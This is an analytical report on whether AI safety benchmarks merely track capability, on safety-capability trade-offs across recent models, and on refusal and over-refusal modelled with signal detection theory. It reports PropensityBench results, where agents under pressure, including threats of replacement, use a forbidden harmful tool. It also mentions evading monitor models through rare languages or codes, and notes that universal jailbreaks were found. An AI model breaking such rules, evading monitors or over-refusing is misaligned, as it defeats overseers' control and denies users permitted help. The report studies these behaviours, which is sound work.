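More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models tend to get more safety training. The developers with the best models may also have worked hardest on safety. Scores on a test that measured only safety could therefore still correlate positively with capability, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a test measures capability.

The base models allow a rough check, because their developers hadn't yet given them any safety training. They come from the same families as the chat models, so the two groups are nearly matched. If developers' effort explained the high correlations, those correlations should mostly disappear in the base models. Instead, the correlation falls only from 0.812 to 0.697 for TruthfulQA and from 0.822 to 0.703 for ETHICS, and it rises slightly for GPQA. For these tests, developers' effort explains at most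 a small part of the correlation.

Developers' effort makes a large difference to how models handle harmful requests. Among base models, more capable ones tended to do worse on human-written jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.792. Among chat models the correlation was −0.314, which could be due to chance. A likely reason for the strong correlation in base models is that the weakest can't write a usable answer to a harmful request, which counts as a failed attack. Post-training then teaches both strong and weak models to refuse, which doesn't require much capability. The negative correlation in base models therefore describes models without safety training, which buyers rarely choose between.

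A capability correlation depends on the models tested as well as the test, so it can change when developers change what they do. WMDP may already be an example. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked its 666 refusals as wrong answers. Ren and colleagues count wrong answers on WMDP as safe. If the most capable models all refused this often, the correlation of −0.886 would weaken or even turn positive without any change to the questions. Ren and colleagues recommend recomputing the correlations regularly as new training techniques come into use.

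### When a correlated test is still worth running

Many properties that improve with capability also matter for safety, and a buyer has good reason to measure them. False medical advice harms a patient just as much when the model's truthfulness could be predicted from its capability.

Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They argue that if a property improves whenever models get larger, it will probably improve without help from safety researchers, who can do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse. They add that developers should claim an improvement in safety only if it exceeds what the gain in capability would have brought anyway.

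They also say that a good safety technique might raise the correlation. If a new training method made robustness to attack improve with model size, robustness would start to correlate with capability, and researchers could move on to other problems. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a test measures the wrong thing or that developers have found a way to solve the problem by making models larger. To tell which, somebody has to look at what the test rewards.

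A rank correlation also doesn't show how high or low the scores are. If the most capable model in a set gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations, and each less capable model does so more often, the correlation between safety and capability is +1, but none of the models is safe enough for a hospital to use. A correlation of 0.8 doesn't determine a model's safety score either. Its square is 0.64, so the capability ranking leaves 36% of the variation in the safety ranking unexplained.

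Sometimes a test mixes capability with a separate property, and a different way of scoring it can isolate the property. Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, is the best example in the paper. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence a model states and what turns out to be true. For yes-or-no outcomes it splits into two parts:

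Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*),

where *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Lower is better. The left-hand part is the calibration error, and the other mostly reflects how accurate the model is.

A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both have a calibration error of 0. But the first model's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second's is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the Brier score makes the more accurate model look much better calibrated.

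Real models show the same effect. Among the chat models, good Brier scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on the same questions. When Ren and colleagues used the square root of the calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 0.201. A trade-off study that measured safety by Brier score would show safety and capability rising together, while one that used calibration error would show almost no relationship.

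### Why a low correlation proves little

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is any good. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation of about zero. The danger is that researchers who want to avoid safetywashing will choose whichever score has the lowest correlation.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* contains a case where this would go badly wrong. A test called R-Judge shows a model 571 records of AI agents at work and asks whether each is unsafe. There are several ways to score the answers:

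| Score | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Result for a model that gives one answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | recognizing harmless records | +0.16 | 1.00 if it always answers "safe" |
| Balanced accuracy | recognizing both kinds equally | +0.71 | 0.50 whichever answer it gives |
| F1 | catching unsafe records with few false alarms | +0.76 | 0.69 if it always answers "unsafe" |

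Specificity seems the least affected by capability, but a model can get a perfect score on it without identifying any unsafe records. Balanced accuracy is a much better measure of whether a model can tell safe records from unsafe ones, but it correlates strongly with MMLU because the task takes some intelligence. F1, the headline score, is also correlated with MMLU, and it is flawed because a model that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models tested.

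Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. In the same study, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models but fell to 0.16 with 20. The correlation between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

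Test format matters too. Desai and colleagues compared tests in which a language model grades free-form answers with tests that have a fixed answer key. They could better predict how closely two tests agreed from whether the tests shared a format than from whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Ren and colleagues built their capability score from benchmarks with fixed answers, whereas jailbreak tests need a judge, so some of the gap between jailbreak scores and capability may come from the format. Format can't explain the whole gap, since MT-Bench also uses a language model as judge and correlates with capability at 0.787.

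Whether a benchmark passes this check can depend on its format and how the researcher scores it. Among chat models, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has a correlation of 0.812 with capability. When the models write their own answers, the correlation is 0.328 if an answer only has to be truthful and 0.729 if it must also be informative. In base models the pattern is reversed (0.747 and 0.496). A weak model can stay truthful by saying it has no comment, which could explain the difference among chat models but not the reversal in base models.

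### Repeating the check on newer models

The chat models Ren and colleagues tested are now old, and their main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o because some of the tests needed internal probabilities that aren't available for those models. Desai and colleagues ran a broader version of the check in 2026 on 53 open and closed models, using 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They sorted the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and compared the correlations within and between these groups rather than computing a single capability score.

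The capability benchmarks behaved as the principal-component method assumes. Reasoning tests correlated as closely with knowledge tests as with each other, so a single score can summarize them with little loss of information. Safety tests with the same label often correlated weakly, and correlations among refusal tests, or among bias tests, were frequently close to zero or negative. A word like "bias" can cover several real but separate problems, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are bad.

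Their results for four kinds of safety test modestly support Ren and colleagues' claim that such tests restate capability. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other kinds of safety test, among models released both before and after October 2024. Ignoring sign, the average correlation with capability tests was only 0.04 higher, or 0.06 among the newer models. The results also show that different kinds of safety test have little in common.

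The evidence is stronger for BBQ, a bias test in HELM Safety. A typical question mentions a man and a woman at the gym and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning tests more closely than it tracks other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.768 between capability and scores on BBQ questions whose answer is in the text, but −0.373 for ambiguous questions like the gym example, so the two types of question need separate scores. Developers still rely on overall BBQ accuracy, which was the only bias benchmark result reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

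Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for a safety equivalent of the capability score. They analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and the best single factor explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. They acknowledge that the data aren't enough to determine whether there are two factors or three, but one is clearly too few. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so how readily a model refuses is almost no help in predicting how truthful it is.

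The correlation between capability and a safety index depends on which tests the index combines. Suppose an index averages two unrelated scores, one with a correlation of 0.8 with capability and the other with a correlation of 0. The index will have a correlation of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, so it will look only moderately tied to capability even though one of its two scores mostly measures capability.

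### Comparing models of equal capability

A researcher who has to use a correlated test can ask a narrower question: among models of equal capability, which are safer? A partial correlation gives an approximate answer. The researcher predicts each of two scores from capability, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what remains. If *r* is the correlation between two safety tests, and *p* and *q* are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

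(*r* − *pq*) / √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²)).

Suppose two truthfulness tests correlate at 0.7 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so capability accounts for nearly all of the agreement between them.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a pair of tests that passes this check. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, safety on AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but they use different tasks and scoring procedures, so the result suggests that they detect a difference between models that capability doesn't explain. OpenAI models grade the answers in both tests, which could account for some of the agreement, but the correlation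 fell only to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, which raises the safety scores of models that couldn't complete its tasks, and adjusting for exam scores may not remove that effect.

Adjusting for capability can also remove real improvements in safety. If the developers of the most capable models put more work into safety, part of the resulting improvement will rise with capability, and the adjustment will subtract it. A study that reports only adjusted scores would then understate how safe the leading models are, so it should report unadjusted scores too. Unadjusted scores are also the right ones for drawing a frontier, because buyers benefit from a model's safety even when it comes from capability.

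## Whether more capable releases are safer or less safe

Studies that score models from 2025 and 2026 on both safety and capability give little support to the release claim that more capable released models are less safe. Most find a weak relationship that could be positive or negative, and a model's developer often predicts its safety better than its capability does. The strong relationships mostly come from safety tests whose scores depend partly on capability.

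### Choices by agents under pressure

In *PropensityBench*, an AI agent gets a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The agent's instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, and up to twelve messages then put growing pressure on the agent, for example by bringing a deadline closer or threatening to replace it. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it ends up using the forbidden tool. That tool needs no inputs, so a model can't score low just because it is too weak to use it.

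The researchers tested 12 models on scenarios about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. The correlation between the models' safety and their user-preference ratings was about 0.10. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so the result rules out only a strong correlation.

| Developer | Share of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool |
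|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 10.5%, o4-mini 15.8%, o3-mini 33.2%, GPT-4o 46.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 12.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 32B 22.9%, Qwen 3 8B 75.2% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 55.4%, Llama 3.1 8B 66.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 77.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.0% |

Differences between developers account for 71% of the variance in these scores. If the 12 models were assigned to the five developers at random, with each developer keeping the same number of models, these differences would still account for 36% on average. The developer therefore seems to matter, but 12 models are too few to show how much.

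The safest models' low scores also apparently depended a good deal on the forbidden tool's name. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warnings in place, o3 used it in 40.3% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4 in 47.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only to 84.3%, so the gap between it and o3 shrank from 68.5 percentage points to 44.

### Resistance to attack

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, but R² does not show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

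According to the institute, the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into building and testing them. Its staff found universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests were about biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily, and the institute saw much less progress in other areas.

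More capability can even help an attacker. Some developers use a second, cheaper model to monitor conversations. A user can evade this monitor by holding a harmful conversation in a rare language or a code that only the main model can interpret.

The institute's data stop at October 2025, but a 2026 test fits its explanation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attacks, while the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. All four were leading models, and every weakness the testers found was to a class of attack that already had a defense.

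### Reasoning models and Concordia's "risk" frontier

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, monitors models from 15 developers for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score for each risk. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were far more capable than other models and about equally safe. If capability reduced safety, the reasoning models should have been less safe, unless their developers had also put more work into safety.

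Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index. Over the preceding year, the highest value that any model had reached rose by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. The index can rise because dangerous capability grows while safety stays the same, so these increases do not necessarily reflect a decline in safety. The highest value to date also cannot fall, and testing more models makes a new high more likely.

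The monitoring also uses Concordia's "risk Pareto frontier", which consists of the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Unlike the usual frontier, which identifies models a buyer should consider, this one identifies models a regulator should worry about because they combine the most capability with the least protection.

Among the five invented models introduced at the start, Ash, Birch and Cedar form the usual frontier. The risk frontier, with capability and then safety scores in parentheses, is Dogwood (55, 60), Elm (75, 65) and Cedar (80, 70). Ash and Birch aren't on it because Cedar is more capable and less safe than both. Cedar is on both frontiers because the most capable model is on both unless another model ties with it on capability.

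Safety rises with capability along the risk frontier, from 60 to 65 to 70, but this is not evidence that capability makes models safer. The upward slope follows from the definition, as the downward slope of the usual frontier does, because the risk frontier excludes any model that is both safer and less capable than another. Concordia found that most models on its risk frontier were reasoning models, which is the expected result if reasoning models are more capable than other models and equally safe.

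Safety differed more clearly between developers than between the two types of model. The GPT and Claude families had low risk indices in all four areas throughout the year, and only they consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Grok's risk index for loss of control rose sharply. The indices for DeepSeek and Qwen rose and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks, which suggests that a developer can reverse a decline in safety.

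### The Center for AI Safety's two indices

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs leading models on the same tests itself and publishes separate indices for capability and risk. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both the text and image capability indices but ninth on the risk index. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on both capability indices and was the safest model, with a risk score of 33.6 on a scale from 0 (best) to 100 (worst).

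These ranks put only two models on the frontier: Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable, and Opus 4.5, the safest. Opus 4.5 was both safer and more capable than all the remaining models. The only trade-off was therefore between these two, and Opus 4.5 ranked one place below Gemini 3 Pro in capability but eight places above it in safety.

The risk index consists of six tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the scores of eight developers' leading models as of May 15, 2026. Lower scores indicate safer models throughout.

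| Model | Risk index | Attacks on agents | Hazardous virology questions | Miscalibration | Lying under pressure | Deception in games | Harm in text adventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
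| Qwen3.6 Max | 56.3 | missing | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 |

Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Opus 4.5 had about half a year earlier, and the new Gemini was still far behind Opus 4.7. But the virology test accounts for 42% of the gap between Opus 4.7 and the new Gemini, and for nearly all of the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Without that test, Opus 4.7 would average 33.3 and GPT-5.5 would average 33.9. The test counts every answer to a hazardous question against a model, although some of those answers would help a legitimate virologist. Five of the eight models refused almost none of the questions, so a developer's decision about one narrow subject can move its model several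 places in the ranking.

The missing score for Qwen3.6 Max also affects the ranking. Its index is an average of five tests, and most of the other models did badly on the test it lacks. If all eight models are compared on the five tests they share, Qwen drops from fifth place to seventh, and Grok 4.3 overtakes GPT-5.5.

A weak relation between these indices is limited evidence about a trade-off, for two reasons. First, the Future of Life Institute says the six risk tests have a low correlation with general capability, which it considers a strength because it guards against safetywashing. In a study of trade-offs, however, this means that the choice of tests partly determines the result. Second, the miscalibration test may favor capable models, because it uses very hard questions, on which models tend to be overconfident. A model that states 90% confidence and gets 20% right is off by 70 points.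 If it learns enough to get 50% right and still states 90% confidence, it is off by only 40 points.

### Advice, and the severity of failures

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 requests for advice from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious options. For example, a stateless person may risk detention by going to the police, and a migrant worker may be unable to leave an employer. The requests don't state these constraints, so the model has to infer them. Another language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on several measures. "Capability" measures whether the user could actually follow the advice, so it is closer to feasibility than to capability in the usual sense. The harm score measures how safe the advice would be to follow, with higher scores meaning safer advice.

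| Change of model | Feasibility | Safety of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.49 |

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability. This describes the Claude and Gemini families fairly well, but OpenAI's models less well. Most of OpenAI's safety gain, though, was in avoiding physical harm (+0.75), with less in avoiding punishment by the user's family, employer or community (+0.23). Across all 15 models, feasibility and safety correlate at 0.92. Four weak models account for part of this, but the correlation is still 0.65 among the other 11.

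Some of that correlation arises because the same judge scores each answer for both safety and feasibility, and some flaws lower both scores. Advice to call a police force that would arrest the caller, for example, fails on both. The data therefore show that models that are better at this kind of advice also give safer advice, up to a point. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the 15 at giving feasible advice, still averaged only 3.08 out of 5 for safety, barely above Kimi K2.6's 3.06. The data provide little evidence about whether models that are better at science or coding also give safer advice.

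*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what models produce when their safeguards fail. It reports that this material becomes both more harmful and more varied as capability, measured by user-preference ratings, increases. The evidence for variety is reasonably good, with a correlation of 0.55 (*p* = 0.018), but the correlation for harmfulness is 0.35 (*p* = 0.149), which could easily be chance. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the harmfulness score rose from 0.40 for the model with 9 billion parameters to 0.66 for the one with 27 billion, but was slightly lower, at 0.63, for the one with 122 billion.

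Even a firm result of this kind would not show that more capable models fail more often. The expected harm from a request is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. If a new model fails half as often and its failures are one and a half times as harmful, expected harm falls by a quarter. Severity, like dangerous knowledge, is likely to grow with capability, because a more knowledgeable model's harmful answers are more likely to work.

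### Separating capability from release date and developer

A plot of safety against capability across released models mixes the effect of capability with the effects of release date and developer. Newer models are usually more capable, and they also benefit from newer safety training. Developers differ in budget and priorities. If the developers with the most capable models also spend the most on safety, capability and safety will rise together even if neither affects the other.

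Models' scores on HELM AIR, a test of refusals, can change a lot in half a year. The test consists of 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies, and a model's score is the share it appropriately refuses. The older scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) and the newer ones from the institute's Summer 2026 index.

| Developer | November 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
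|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 0.93 | GPT-5.5: 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.86 | −0.04 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B: 0.79 | Qwen3.6 Max: 0.86 | +0.07 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.74 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.77 | +0.03 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5-Air: 0.55 | GLM 5.1: 0.94 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek | R1: 0.48 | V4 Pro: 0.78 | +0.30 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 0.40 | Grok 4.3: 0.77 | +0.37 |

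The three developers with the lowest scores in 2025 all gained at least 0.30, while the others' scores hardly changed. A plot that combined both rounds would show newer, more capable models refusing more, mostly because a few developers had started to take refusals seriously. Part of Z.ai's gain may come from the switch from a lighter model to a flagship. The test also doesn't measure whether models with higher scores refuse harmless requests more often.

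A regression can separate these effects if the data allow it. It fits the equation

safety = *a* + *b* × capability + *c* × release date + error,

where *a* is a different constant for each developer. The constants absorb lasting differences between developers, *c* captures general progress over time, and *b* is the change in safety that goes with one extra point of capability when the developer and the date stay the same.

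Suppose two developers each release one model a year.

| Year | Developer A: capability, safety | Developer B: capability, safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50, 85 | 60, 60 |
| 2025 | 60, 87 | 70, 62 |
| 2026 | 70, 89 | 80, 64 |

Each developer's models get safer as they get more capable, by 2 points for every 10 points of capability. A single line through all six models slopes downward, making 10 extra points of capability seem to lower safety by 5.4 points, only because B makes more capable models and cares less about safety. Adding the developer constants removes this downward slope.

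The regression still can't show whether those 2 points come from capability or from a year of progress in safety training, because every model is exactly 10 points more capable than the one from the year before. Separating the two effects requires a model that breaks this pattern. Suppose developer A also releases a small model in 2026 with a capability of 60. If its safety is 89, the same as the large 2026 model's, the gain came from the year of progress in safety training. If its safety is 87, the same as that of the equally capable 2025 model, the gain came from capability.

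Capability and date are rarely perfectly correlated in real data, but even a correlation of 0.9 within developers makes the margin of error on *b* about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated. Small samples widen the margin further. An analysis of the 12 models in *PropensityBench* would have to estimate five developer constants and two slopes, which leaves only five degrees of freedom.

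Models of different sizes that one developer released at about the same time give a cleaner comparison. In *PropensityBench*, o3 was 5.3 points safer than the smaller o4-mini, and the larger of the two Llama 3.1 models was 11.1 points safer than the other, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was 11 points less safe than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the advice test, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models was safer by 0.09 points out of 5. These four pairs don't show that larger models are generally safer or less safe.

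In the scores that Iranmanesh and colleagues published for 15 models, one extra point of feasibility goes with 0.47 extra points of safety. Adding a separate constant for each developer lowers this to 0.39, and leaving out the two gpt-oss models as well lowers it to 0.23. So the relation stays positive within developers, but its size depends heavily on these two weak models. The adjustment is only partial because it leaves out the release date, which probably explains some of the remaining relation.

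Developer constants have a weakness too, because they don't allow for changes in a company's approach to safety. A single constant for xAI would fit neither Grok 4's 0.40 nor Grok 4.3's 0.77.

### The sign and size of the relation

Two of the studies compare a general measure of capability with how models behave when tempted to break a rule or when attacked. Capability explains about 1% of the variation in one study and 10% in the other. The true relation could be somewhat stronger, particularly for agents, and the data don't show whether it is positive or negative. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a near-zero average within single organizations, which also suggests that the relation is weak.

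This is evidence against the strong form of the release claim, that a developer at the top of the capability rankings must be near the bottom for safety. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second for capability and first for safety. The evidence is equally strong against the hope that more capable models will be safer. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for capability but ninth for safety, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break.

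Developers may face a trade-off between safety and capability even if the two are only weakly correlated across released models. A company can hold back a capable model that fails its safety tests, or spend more on safety as its models improve, and data on released models would not show either.

Measures of dangerous knowledge and failure severity are exceptions, since they tend to get worse as capability grows. Concordia's risk index partly fits this pattern because it includes dangerous capability. The safety of advice on difficult personal situations is also an exception, but it tends to improve with capability because safe advice requires the model to understand the situation. Scores on refusal tests have also risen in newer models, but the pattern of the gains suggests that developers' choices caused them.

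Honesty under pressure doesn't fit either group. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 both did well on the risk index's lying test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as badly as Mistral Large 3. A developer's newer model can also do worse than its earlier one. The Future of Life Institute notes that deception and manipulation both increased in Grok 4.1, though xAI's models were refusing far more harmful requests by the following spring.

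## Whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones

Making a model stricter usually makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The evidence from comparing different models is mixed. Two studies find that models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, with correlations above 0.8, and two find almost no relation. A simple theory of how refusals work can explain all four results.

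### Suspicion scores and thresholds

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, fits refusals well. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of harmless requests, because a crime novelist and a poisoner may ask about the same poison in almost the same words. Any threshold will therefore lead the model to answer some harmful requests, refuse some harmless ones, or both.

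Let the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests have the same spread but a mean of *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the usual measure of discrimination. For a threshold *t*,

over-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

harmful compliance rate = Φ(*t* − *d*′),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

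| Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled if *d*′ = 2 | Harmful requests fulfilled if *d*′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% |

A developer whose model has a *d*′ of 2 can raise the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 and cut over-refusal from 15.9% to 6.7%, but this nearly doubles harmful compliance. If the developer instead improves *d*′ to 3 and sets the threshold at 1.5, both error rates are 6.7%.

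Nobody can see the suspicion scores directly, but the two refusal rates are enough to estimate discrimination:

*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused),

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. A model that refuses 84.1% of harmful requests and 15.9% of harmless ones has a *d*′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that refuses 90% of both has a *d*′ of 0, because its refusals carry no information about which requests are harmful.

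Two developers whose models are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones may still choose very different refusal thresholds. The threshold that minimizes expected loss is *d*′/2 + ln(*k*)/*d*′, where *k* is the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, divided by how many times worse it is to fulfil a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. Suppose *d*′ is 2 and 99 requests in 100 are harmless. A developer who considers harmful compliance 10 times as bad as over-refusal should set the threshold at about 2.1, and the model will refuse 1.6% of harmless requests and 44% of harmful ones. A developer who considers it 1,000 times as bad should set the threshold at about −0.2, and the model will refuse 56% of harmless requests and 98% of harmful ones. The second model will look much safer and much more annoying, but only because its developer weighs the two errors differently.

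### Studies that find a strong link

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, tested 32 models on requests that sound dangerous but aren't. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and then rewrite each one into five harmless prompts on a similar theme. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. This left 80,000 prompts, such as a question about how to make street art while avoiding legal consequences. For a harder test, the researchers picked about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. They also tested the models on about 600 harmful prompts.

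Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also refused more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Among the eight Llama models, the correlation was 0.92. OpenAI's successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo are another example of this pattern.

| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | 5.3% | 1.4 |
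| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 38.4% | 7.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 37.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.7% | 3.5% | 3.0 |

From the oldest to the newest release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, over-refusal fell by 45 percentage points and compliance with harmful prompts rose by 33, while the model's ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones was the same in both. GPT-4 Turbo matched the newest GPT-3.5 Turbo on over-refusal but answered less than a tenth as many harmful prompts, so a better model largely removed the trade-off seen across the GPT-3.5 releases.

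The June 2023 release looks better on the full set of 80,000 prompts, where over-refusal fell from 34.7% to 2.4% and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 percentage points. OpenAI seems to have made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the easier cases, as well as less likely to refuse overall.

Cui and colleagues also changed the threshold of individual models by adding a system prompt that told them to be both helpful and safe. The newest GPT-3.5's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on the harmful prompts and about 55 points on the hard harmless ones, and its *d*′ stayed at about 1.4. Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on the harmful prompts but only about 10 points on the harmless ones, so its *d*′ rose from 1.9 to about 2.3. Changing only the instructions can therefore improve discrimination somewhat, although all four models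 tested refused more harmless prompts than before.

A model's threshold for refusing can also vary by subject, and an overall refusal rate averages over these differences. GPT-4o refused none of the hard harmless prompts about sex but answered 46.8% of the harmful ones. On self-harm, it refused 13.0% of the harmless prompts and answered none of the harmful ones. Claude 3 Opus refused about 90% or more of the hard harmless prompts in every category except sex, where it refused 39.2%. It also answered more harmful prompts there than in any other category.

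Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page combines the two error rates into one accuracy score, the share of 300 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, that a model handles correctly. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B scored 0.50, the same as a model that refused everything would. The best of the 26 models, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.92. Accuracy roughly indicates how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it also depends on the model's threshold for refusing. The three GPT-3.5 releases scored 0.61, 0.83 and 0.72 in order of release, partly because accuracy is highest when the threshold is about midway between the harmful and harmless prompts.

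The other study that found a strong link, SSP-Bench by Deniz and colleagues, used newer models. It found a rank correlation of 0.836 between how safely models handled harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. That figure matches the correlation across the 20 models outside Google's Gemma 3 family. Including the four Gemma 3 models lowers it to about 0.77, because all four rarely refused harmless prompts but still handled at least 84% of the harmful ones safely.

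Deniz and colleagues conclude that the models have a single refusal–compliance axis, and some of their results fit this remarkably well.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 7.2% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 16.1% | 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.1% | 21.8% | 2.7 |

The top three models come from three different companies but distinguish harmful from harmless prompts almost equally well. They differ mainly in their threshold for refusing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in the last row, doesn't fit on a single scale from permissive to cautious, because it was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini but refused three times as many harmless prompts.

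### Studies that find almost none

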